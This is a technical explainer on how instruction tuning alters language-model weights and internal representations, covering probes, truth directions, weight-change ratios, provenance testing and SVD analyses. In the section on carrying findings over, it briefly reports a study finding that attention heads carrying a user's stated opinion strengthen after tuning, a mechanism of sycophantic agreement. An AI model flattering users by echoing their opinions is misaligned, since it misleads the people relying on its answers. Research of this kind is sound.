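# How instruction tuning changes the weights and internal concepts of pre-trained language models

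## What instruction tuning does, and what it means for a finding to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pre-train the network on a huge collection of general text to produce a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

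Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, generally examine one kind of model at a time. They did much of their foundational work on base models, while almost everyone else uses tuned ones. Whether a finding carries over to tuned models depends on what instruction tuning does to the network and on what the finding is.

### One loss, used twice

Pre-training and instruction tuning minimise the same quantity. Write $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of a text and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is

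$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to each token that did in fact come next. A line of pre-training text might be "Tiramisu is an Italian dessert made with coffee and mascarpone", and every token in it counts.

An instruction-tuning example pairs a request with a response. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by". A base model might well continue the request with another one, such as a request for a cake recipe, because a list of requests is plausible text. After tuning, the model is likely to continue with a tiramisu recipe.

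Developers usually count the loss on the response only. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the general case with one weight for the tokens of the prompt $P$ and another for those of the response $R$. For a single example,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p\sum_j \log p_\theta(p_j \mid p_{<j}) + \lambda_r\sum_j \log p_\theta(r_j \mid P, r_{<j})\Big],$$

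where $N$ is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. Setting both weights to 1 gives back the pre-training loss, on different text. Setting $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$ gives conventional instruction tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models at various settings, and the conventional one never had the best average over their five benchmarks, so the zero is more a habit of the field than a discovery.

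Training can still change how the model processes the prompt when the prompt tokens have zero weight in the loss. The response probabilities depend on what the network computed at the prompt tokens, so the training signal flows back through those computations too. The zero weight only stops the model from being trained to predict the user's words.

Developers wrap the instruction and the response in a chat template to mark where one ends and the other begins. The template that Hewitt and colleagues use consists of a start-of-text marker, a tag for the user's turn, the instruction, a tag for the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. The wording of the tags hardly matters, since their conclusions stood when they replaced the meaningful tags with arbitrary letters. But a model that hasn't been trained on the template can fail to handle it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder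 features* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The paper therefore uses plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned one, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the format.

The amount of tuning data varies widely. The LIMA dataset, which Hewitt and colleagues used, has 1,030 training examples. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) counts 939,344 conversations in the mixture used to tune the open model OLMo 2. Pre-training and instruction tuning are also less distinct than their definitions suggest, because developers increasingly put instruction data into pre-training. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included an early OLMo model in their study, because its developers had not deliberately added any. For most other base models, outsiders cannot be sure whether the pre-training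 data included instruction data.

### SFT models and instruct models

Instruction tuning also goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and it is seldom the end of the process. Most released assistants have had preference training as well, or reinforcement learning, or both. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, each example has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The loss for one example, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) write it in their survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, is

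$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the one this stage started from), $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model is no longer learning to imitate a given text. The same is true of reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and a reward determines which of them become more likely.

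Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, therefore distinguish an SFT model, which has had instruction tuning and nothing later, from an instruct model, which has been through all of post-training. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, and its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 have no public intermediate checkpoints. Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the model card that Tsatsos (2026) cites in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Comparing that model with its base therefore measures the combined effect of both.

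Comparing only the base and final models can mislead about the effect of instruction tuning. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and scored the answers by $d'$, a sensitivity index that is 0 when the answers order the texts no better than chance and negative when they order them backwards. For OLMo 2 on textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 with instruction tuning and then changed little, ending at −0.44, so the final model would have been a reasonable substitute for the SFT model. For the conversational version of OLMo 3 on short chat messages, $d'$ declined only with preference training, from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO. Someone comparing only the base and final models would have wrongly attributed that decline to instruction tuning. Most of Laubrock's cases resemble the OLMo 2 one, but an SFT checkpoint is needed to tell which ones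 do.

The SFT checkpoint also has to come from the right training lineage. Du and colleagues use a Llama SFT model that a group outside Meta tuned on its own data (the Tülu 3 mixture). Comparing this model with the base model isolates instruction tuning, but it is not an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model, which was tuned separately.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates that vector layer by layer. The model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) mainly study in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector at a token is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. It adds two terms, leaving aside some rescaling:

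$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{FFN}(h).$$

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of several heads. At each token, a head computes how much to draw from every earlier token and adds in a weighted mixture of their information. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", which comes later, but the vector at the full stop can carry information about both the city and the country.

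The feed-forward network (FFN) works on one token at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the next-token probabilities.

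A weight is an entry in one of these matrices and is fixed after training. An activation is a vector that the network computes at a given layer and token, so it depends on the input. Instruction tuning changes only the weights. It replaces each matrix $W$ of the base model with $W+\Delta W$, and any change in the activations for a given input results from all the $\Delta W$ together.

A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some concept varies. The simplest recipe for finding one is to subtract averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" along with false ones of the same form, and took

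$$t = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

the mean activation over the true statements minus the mean over the false ones. The projection $t\cdot h$ then gives a score for any new statement with activation $h$. A classifier built on such a score is a linear probe, and researchers also train probes by logistic regression, which generally yields a somewhat different direction from the same data. A feature is a direction too, but one that comes out of a trained dictionary instead of from labelled examples. It is active on few inputs, and people can often put a name to it.

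### Four claims in one

Marks and Tegmark studied base models from the LLaMA-2 family. Poulis and colleagues tested how far those results generalise, using four instruct models and no base model. Both papers are about truth in language models, so it is easy to overlook that they studied different kinds. Researchers also carry tools over from base models to tuned ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied feature dictionaries from the Gemma Scope collection, derived only from base-model activations, to both the base and the tuned model. Tsatsos considers an auditor who has a working probe and would like to keep using it when the developer releases a successor model.

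When someone reports that a finding transfers, they may mean that the same component is involved, that the same direction encodes the concept, that intervening on the direction has the same effect, or that the concept is active on the same inputs. The truth direction for cities is a good example for distinguishing these meanings.

Patching tests whether the same component is involved. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that ended with a true statement, that Toronto is in Canada, and stored its activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, which made the statement false, swapped in one stored activation at one layer and token, and measured how far the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE" moved. In LLaMA-2-13B, the influential places were the city name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Du and colleagues mapped the influential places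 in a base model and its tuned versions and found the maps almost identical. But activations at the same location may not be interchangeable. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model nearly always worked, while patching the tuned model's into the base model often failed. A shared component can also change in strength. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning and found that the heads that retrieve answers were nearly unchanged, while those that carry a user's stated opinion had become stronger.

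For the direction itself, one can compute $t$ in each model and take the cosine of the angle between the two,

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{t_{\text{base}}\cdot t_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert t_{\text{base}}\rVert\,\lVert t_{\text{tuned}}\rVert},$$

or one can apply the base model's probe to the tuned model and see whether it still classifies. These are different tests. Tsatsos, working with harmful and harmless requests instead of cities, found that the direction turned by 17° to 35° in successor models while the accuracy of the base model's probe hardly moved. This is less odd than it sounds. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within 3° of a right angle, so 35° is still close, and a probe only needs the two groups to stay on their own sides of its boundary. The opposite can happen as well: if tuning shifts all activations by the same amount, the angle stays at zero and the boundary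 ends up in the wrong place.

A direction that classifies well may still have little effect on the output when added to the activations. Testing for the same effect therefore requires steering, which means replacing $h$ by $h+\lambda t$, with a chosen strength $\lambda$, and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark derived two directions from the same city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, one by logistic regression and one by subtracting means, and added each to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. How well a direction classifies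 can thus differ from how well it steers, even within one model, and the size of the gap depends on the model. A probe that stays accurate after tuning is therefore only weak evidence that steering with it still works.

The last claim, about inputs, is the easiest to forget, because a test on the original dataset cannot show that it fails. Laubrock tested OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model with a checkpoint for each stage. Every checkpoint he tried judged plain statements about cities almost perfectly. He then trained a probe on the plain statements within each checkpoint and applied it to negated ones, like "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base models, the probe had the wrong sign and scored false statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus). After instruction tuning, the sign was right (+0.69 and +3.05). The base models' apparent truth direction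 was apparently closer to "this city and this country belong together", which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated.

A probe trained on negated statements separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly in every base model that Laubrock tested, so the change of sign doesn't show that the base models lacked a usable representation of truth for negated sentences. It also doesn't directly show how one fixed vector fares when moved from a base model to a tuned one, because he trained the plain-statement probes afresh in each checkpoint. He read them at a single depth, two thirds of the way up, and other studies found that the relation between plain and negated statements changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, and it resolved in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw plain and negated statements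 separate in opposite directions in the early layers of a base model and line up in later ones. Laubrock's probe results therefore fit two explanations: tuning may have created the right relation between "not" and truth in his two models, or it may have moved that relation to an earlier layer.

Inputs can differ in format as well as in negation, and people mostly use tuned models in conversation. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements did quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Tsatsos fed all his models raw text without any template so that base and successor would process exactly the same tokens. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the conversational format in which people mostly use the successors.

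## Choosing a pair of models and measuring how far apart they are

To find out what tuning changed, an investigator needs the tuned model and the exact base model it started from. On Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, uploaders can name this parent model in a tag. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) established 383 parent–child pairs and treated the tag as the most reliable evidence. Where the tag was missing, it relied on model names, descriptions and the similarity of the weights. Some tuned models have no published parent. According to *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B is one of these, so nobody outside its developer can compare it with its base model.

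The training stages between the two checkpoints also matter. For Llama-3.1-8B, a claim about instruction tuning should be tested on the Tülu 3 SFT model, not only on Meta's instruct version.

Similar weights are weak evidence that one model was fine-tuned from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, so it can show that they are related but not which came first. To work out the order, the paper uses a third checkpoint from the same family, which can also help distinguish a parent and child from two siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent). Siblings can be about as close to each other as a child is to its parent. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned models (decision-making encoders, not chat models), the original weights had a norm of 1,427. One fine-tuning run moved them by 6.34,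 and a second run from the same starting point ended 6.67 away from the first. Subtracting one sibling from the other cancels whatever both runs learned, which is most of what an investigator studying instruction tuning wants to measure.

### The relative weight change

The usual measure of how far a matrix moved is the size of the change divided by the size of the original:

$$r(W)=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F},$$

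where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, computed this ratio for eight pairs of base and instruct models, averaging over the matrices in each layer, along with the cosine between the old and new entries.

| Base and instruct pair | Mean relative change | Cosine, range over layers |
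|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.990–0.995 |

The two columns give nearly the same information, because $r\approx\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ when tuning leaves the norm of a matrix about the same. Even a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a change of 14%. The changes are small, but post-training altered all 291 weight tensors of Llama-3.1-8B and all but two of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B.

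The table isn't a reliable ranking of how much post-training each model had, because the models also differ in size, architecture and data, and Wang warns that eight pairs are too few to separate these factors. Such a ranking would fit Wang's description of Mistral's post-training as mostly supervised fine-tuning and Llama 3.2's as heavier on reinforcement learning. A small ratio also doesn't imply a small change in behaviour. All eight pairs were released in 2024, so anyone working with a newer model should measure its ratio, which takes only the two sets of weights.

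Wu and colleagues use a different ratio, and it is the source of a figure that is easy to misread. They report that the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version differ by less than 2% on average. Their definition is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sum|W_B-W_I|}{\sum|W_B|+\sum|W_I|},$$

with $W_B$ for the base weights, $W_I$ for the instruct weights and the sums running over all entries. The denominator contains both models. Since the two sums in it are nearly equal, $\sigma$ is about half of what one gets by dividing the change by the base weights alone. The value for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.016, which therefore means a change of about 3.2%. Wang's 4.5% for the same pair is still higher, probably in part because squaring the entries gives more weight to the largest changes. In the other pairs that Wu and colleagues measured, $\sigma$ stayed below 0.05 and was smaller in larger models.

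Gemma v1 2B, an early open model from Google, is the standard example of a pair that is not this close. Its base and chat weights are unusually far apart, and feature dictionaries trained on the base model failed on the chat model. Wang also found that the gap was about ten times as large in the first Gemma generation as in Gemma 2. If that ratio holds for Gemma-2-2B, whose change is 0.049, the first-generation change would be around half the size of the weights.

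### What a distant parent does to the comparison

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shows what happens with a parent that is genuine but too far back. Its developers took the general base model Qwen2.5-7B and continued pre-training it on a large body of code before any instruction tuning. Suppose someone compares a tuned Coder model with the general base. Writing $W_0$ for the general base, $W_1$ for the code-trained base and $W_2$ for the tuned model, the measured difference is

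$$W_2-W_0=(W_2-W_1)+(W_1-W_0).$$

Wang measured a cosine of 0.637 and a relative change of 0.831 between Coder and the general base. If instruction tuning moved the Coder model as far as post-training moved the general one (a relative change of 0.015), it would account for less than 2% of the length of that difference. Any change the investigator then found, such as a rotated probe direction or a new feature, would most likely result from the code training.

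Wang's text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.47 for four such code and mathematics models, but the accompanying table lists 0.831 for one of them. The formula above suggests that the ratios were calculated in two ways. The model listed at 0.831 has a cosine of 0.637, which implies a ratio of 0.85, whereas the other three ratios are a little under half of what their cosines imply. Those three seem to have both models in the denominator, as $\sigma$ does. On the ordinary scale, all four models would have changed by roughly 0.6 to 0.95 of the size of their weights.

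Wang also tested whether layers from two models still work together. The test replaces one layer of the tuned model with the mixture $\alpha W_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)W_{\text{tuned}}$, moves $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and records the next-token loss on Wikipedia text. In four ordinary instruct models, no single layer raised the loss by more than 0.0062. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model, mixing in the first layer of the general base raised it by as much as 9.09, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by a factor of almost 9,000. The test can also reveal a single incompatible layer in a pair that looks acceptable. In Llama-3.2-1B, mixing most layers made no difference, but mixing the last one raised the loss by 2.76, which an average over layers would have hidden.

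### When the numbers mislead

All these ratios compare the weights entry by entry, so they make sense only if neuron 500 in one model corresponds to neuron 500 in the other. Wang shuffled the feed-forward neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rearranged the matrices on both sides to match, so the layer computed exactly the same function. Its cosine with the instruct model's layer still dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high cosines of ordinary pairs therefore show that post-training leaves the neurons in place, but a low cosine could mean either that the parent is distant or that its neurons were reordered. Rescaling causes a similar problem. When Wang multiplied the channels of one normalisation step by random factors and adjusted the next matrices to compensate, the cosine stayed at 0.94 or above while the relative change grew by a factor of 7 to 23, which is a good reason to report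 both measures.

Developers rarely shuffle neurons in a normal release, but someone hiding a model's origin might. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) simulated such disguises and found that plain weight comparisons lost accuracy or failed, while their own lineage score was unaffected. Their score also separates true descendants from distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs and may behave like it without inheriting its weights.

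*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) measures the similarity of two models' weights in a way that allows for reordered neurons. For each neuron's weight vector in one model, it finds the vector anywhere in the other model's corresponding matrix with the highest absolute cosine similarity. It fits a Gumbel distribution (a standard model for maxima) to these highest similarities, does the same in the opposite direction, and averages the two location parameters. Every matrix Min and Wang compared between base and instruct versions of Yi-1.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2 scored above 0.7. The scores followed one pattern for the two feed-forward matrices, another for the matrices that determine which tokens attention draws on, and a third for the matrices that determine what information it carries over. Min and Wang conclude that the tuned models largely keep the same foundational knowledge. The scores alone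 can't establish this, because they don't measure what effect the remaining differences have.

### Moving an update from one model to the other

Wu and colleagues tested in a more practical way whether the two models are compatible. They trained the base model on 2,000 instruction examples to get new weights $W_B^+$, and added the resulting update to the instruct model:

$$W_I^+=W_I+(W_B^+-W_B).$$

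For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained the instruct model directly on the same examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over 19 benchmarks was 54.8 for the unmodified instruct model, 56.0 after direct training and 56.2 with the transplanted update. The difference was larger for Qwen-3-4B, where direct training lowered the average from 68.0 to 65.7 and the transplanted update raised it to 69.4. Direct training was slightly better for Falcon3-10B (60.1 against 59.7) and Yi-6B (23.5 against 23.3), although Wu and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms it.

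For interpretability, it matters more that the transplant works at all than whether it beats direct training. An update calculated for the base weights improved a model with different weights, which would be hard to explain if post-training had given the neurons new roles. The effect also depended on how much of the update was applied. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.2 on mathematics benchmarks without the update, 59.0 with half of it, 59.5 with all of it, and 57.9 with twice the update.

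The evidence is weaker for transferring updates from an instruct model to its base model. Wu and colleagues trained both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions. Adding the base model's update to the instruct model raised the instruct model's average on medical benchmarks from 32.2 to 34.9, but adding the instruct model's update to the base model lowered the base model's average from 29.5 to 29.2. This resembles the asymmetry that Du and colleagues found when patching activations, though a drop of 0.3 points in one small model is weak evidence.

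*GIFT* (2026) lists several relatives of this method. Two of them, Chat Vector and RE-Adapt, take the difference between instruct and base weights and add it to a base model that has since been trained on another language or subject, so that it can follow instructions too. Every such difference also includes unintended changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) addresses this with a control run. It trains the base model on a mix of replayed text and documents meant to instil a belief, so subtracting the original weights would leave the effects of both. It therefore trains a second copy of the base on the replayed text alone and subtracts that copy's weights instead. A published instruct model comes without such a control, so its $\Delta W$ includes the effects of simply training for longer.

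### Measuring activations on two kinds of input

A weight change is a single fixed quantity, but its effect depends on the input. If a matrix receives the vector $x$, tuning changes its output by $\Delta W x$. Plain gradient descent builds $\Delta W$ out of the vectors $x_i$ that the matrix received during training, each paired with a gradient $g_i$ at its output. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_i g_i x_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W x=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

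The change is large when $x$ resembles the training inputs and small when it is nearly at right angles to them. Real optimisers rescale the gradients, so this is only approximately true in practice, but it is a reason to expect more change on instructions than on ordinary text.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) observed this in Gemma-2-9B in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran a set of texts through a model and stored each layer's activation at the last token of each text. For each text and layer, they listed the 10 other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of two layers is the share of these 10 neighbours that appears in both layers' lists, averaged over all texts. With 2,048 texts, chance agreement would be about 0.005.

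On web text, mostly news articles, corresponding layers of the base and instruct models had similar neighbours at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the neighbours were still similar in the early layers but much less so in the later ones. Wolfram and Schein show this as heatmaps and give no figures for the drop.

They offer two explanations. Later layers may do the work that instruction tuning targets, while earlier layers parse the input, which both models need to do. Or the developers may have trained only the later layers. Wang's measurements are evidence against the second explanation, at least for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the relative change was between 0.04 and 0.08 in every layer. Comparing the models at the last token probably contributes too. At the end of a news excerpt, both models have to predict more news. At the end of a request for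 a recipe, the base model may predict another request while the tuned model predicts an answer, and one would expect that difference to show in the layers closest to the output.

A test on web text alone therefore understates the change, because pre-training already covered such text and little in tuning pushes the model to process it differently. Someone who ran only this test on Gemma-2-9B would conclude that the base and instruction-tuned versions have interchangeable internal representations. They might then take a late-layer probe trained on the base model and apply it to the tuned model on user requests, where the two models' representations differ.

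The neighbour measure has a blind spot of its own. If tuning rotated all the activations at a layer together, every text would keep its neighbours and the score would stay perfect, but a fixed probe from the base model could fail. Because the two models share their coordinates, one can also compare activations directly, on the same tokens:

$$d_\ell(x)=\frac{\lVert h^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(x)-h^{\text{base}}_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{base}}_\ell(x)\rVert},$$

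where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Computing $d_\ell$ for every layer, once on web text and once on instructions, shows where the base model's directions are most at risk.

### Errors to check for

The embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, needs separate treatment. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, about 81% of its entries were bit-for-bit identical after fine-tuning, against 2% to 7% in the other parts of the network that the study lists. This is probably because a token's vector hardly changes unless the token occurs in the tuning data. The average change over the whole matrix can therefore be small even when a few rows have changed a lot, and the rows for the chat template's special tokens are the first to check. If the developers added tokens, the two matrices also have different numbers of rows, so the comparison has to match rows by token.

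Less than 1% of tokens have activations far longer than the rest, but these can dominate an average. They occur mostly on the start-of-text marker and early newlines. If one token in 500 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, and all the activations change by the same percentage, that token contributes about 20 times as much to the summed squared difference as the other 499 combined. It is safer to report these tokens separately and use medians for the rest.

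The chat template can create or hide differences between the models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) keeps the input format fixed within each pair of base and instruct models, so that a difference in format can't be mistaken for an effect of training. But a shared format may suit only one of the models, as with chat prompts for Qwen3-1.7B. Running both models on both formats takes little extra work and separates the effect of format from the effect of training. The template also interferes with measurements at the last token, because every templated prompt ends in the same few tokens. Wolfram and Schein mention no template in their Gemma comparison, so their result is about instructions themselves, and the gap in a real chat could be larger or smaller.

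## Finding the shape of the weight change

Two weight changes of the same relative size can have very different effects. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and its entries have a standard deviation of 0.02. Its Frobenius norm is 4,096 × 0.02, or about 82, so a relative change of 2% has a norm of about 1.6. If tuning scatters that change at random over all the entries, each entry moves by about 0.0004, and $\Delta W$ adds a vector of length at most 0.05 to the output for any unit-length input. If tuning puts the whole change into a single direction, $\Delta W$ adds a vector of length 1.6 for one unit-length input. A random matrix like the original typically turns a unit-length input into an output of length 1.3, so for that one input the change is larger than the original output.

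The two changes are equally large when averaged over random inputs, each adding about 0.026. They differ only on particular inputs, so measuring the norm or testing arbitrary vectors cannot distinguish them.

### Singular value decomposition

The standard tool for describing the shape of a matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

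The right singular vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal input directions, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are orthogonal output directions. The matrix multiplies the input's component along each $v_i$ by the singular value $s_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and the squares of all the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

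The SVD can decompose $\Delta W$ itself. The ratio $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2/s_1^2$, called the stable rank, is a rough count of the directions that share the change. It is 1 for the concentrated change above and about 1,000 for the scattered one.

The alternative is to decompose the base and tuned matrices separately and compare the parts. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) does this for four base models, each paired with an instruct model and with a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on long worked solutions. It reports two regularities.

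The first concerns the singular values. Post-training multiplied nearly all of them by the same factor, across layers and across most types of matrix. He and Cao averaged the factor over the largest 90% of singular values, because the smallest ones fluctuate:

| Base model | Instruct model, all matrices | Reasoning model, attention output matrix | Reasoning model, other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
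| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The other regularity concerns the singular vectors. Writing $U'$ and $V'$ for the tuned model's vectors, He and Cao computed the matrices $Q_U=U^{\top}U'$ and $Q_V=V^{\top}V'$, which describe how each set rotated. The two rotations were nearly the same. He and Cao therefore summarise post-training as

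$$W_{\text{tuned}}\approx (UQ)(\alpha\Sigma)(VQ)^{\top},$$

with one number $\alpha$ and one rotation $Q$. They read this as evidence that post-training reorients a semantic space that pre-training has already built, and that the quality of pre-training therefore limits what post-training can achieve.

### What any small update would do

These patterns are only informative about training if an arbitrary change of the same size would not produce them. For the rotations, perturbation theory gives the answer. Let $e=U^{\top}\Delta W\,V$ be the weight change written in the base model's singular vectors. Let $a_{ij}$ be the amount of the old $u_i$ that the update mixes into the new $u_j$, and $b_{ij}$ the same for the right vectors. To first order, an off-diagonal entry of the change must satisfy

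$$e_{ij}=a_{ij}s_j-s_i b_{ij}.$$

Because the new vectors must stay at right angles, $a_{ji}=-a_{ij}$ and $b_{ji}=-b_{ij}$. Writing the same equation with $i$ and $j$ exchanged, then subtracting and adding, gives

$$a_{ij}-b_{ij}=\frac{e_{ij}-e_{ji}}{s_i+s_j},\qquad a_{ij}+b_{ij}=\frac{e_{ij}+e_{ji}}{s_j-s_i}.$$

The difference between the two rotations stays small because its denominator is a sum of singular values. The part they share is divided by a gap between singular values, and most of these gaps are tiny in a large matrix, so it can be large. In the scattered example, two neighbouring singular values near 1.3 are about 0.0006 apart, and $e_{ij}+e_{ji}$ is typically about 0.0006 too. The shared mixing is then of order 1, so the neighbouring vectors mix almost freely, although the first-order formula is not exact for mixing this large. The left and right rotations still differ by only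 about 0.0002.

When two singular values are almost equal, the choice of singular vectors for them is almost arbitrary, but the left and right vectors must change together because each $u_i$ is paired with its $v_i$. Similarly, a tiny dent in a nearly circular ellipse can turn its long axis by a large angle while hardly changing its shape.

The result does not depend on the first-order approximation. He and Cao score the mismatch as $\lVert Q_U^{\top}Q_V-I\rVert_F/n$, where $n$ is the number of singular vectors. For a square matrix this equals

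$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert UV^{\top}-U'V'^{\top}\rVert_F,$$

and the product $UV^{\top}$ barely moves under a small update unless many singular values are close to zero. The score also has a low ceiling. For a matrix of width 4,096, two completely unrelated rotations would score only about 0.022, so a value that looks tiny on a plot needs a reference point. By a rough calculation, the random 2% change would score a little under 0.001.

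He and Cao don't include a random update of equal norm as a control. They use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a different pre-trained model with the same architecture, as their comparison, and find that the rotations match much less well. But that model is far from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in weight space, so the comparison can distinguish small changes from large ones but not trained changes from random ones. The two models are also related, since Qwen's developers made the mathematics model by continuing to pre-train the general one. This may be why He and Cao still find a faint match between the rotations.

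Several of their other observations follow from the same formulas. The vectors with the largest singular values hardly rotated, as expected when those values are far apart. Models trained with reinforcement learning showed even closer matches than supervised ones. He and Cao take this as a sign that the two kinds of training have equivalent effects on the weights, but a smaller update would also produce a closer match. The rotations matched at every checkpoint of a five-epoch fine-tuning run, as they would for any sequence of small updates.

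The claim that post-training preserves the column space of each matrix is even weaker. The column space of a full-rank square matrix is the entire space, so any two such matrices of the same size have the same column space, however they were trained.

The scaling of the singular values is a more substantial finding, at least for some models. A random update hardly changes most singular values, so it would give scaling factors very close to 1. The factors for the Llama and Qwen2.5-14B instruct models are not far from this. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Wang measured a relative change of 4.5%, a uniform shrinkage of 0.4% accounts for less than 1% of the squared norm of $\Delta W$. But a random update would not produce the 10% shrinkage in the mathematics models or the factor of 1.4 in the reasoning models.

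Weight decay may explain the shrinkage, because it multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 at each training step. With the learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ that He and Cao used in their own run and a common decay coefficient of 0.1, it would take about 2,000 steps to shrink the weights by 0.4% and more than 50,000 to shrink them by 10%. Weight decay therefore plausibly explains the shrinkage in Llama, but probably not in the mathematics models. The factor of 1.4 appears in all four reasoning models, but all four come from DeepSeek, so it may reflect DeepSeek's training setup rather than reasoning itself.

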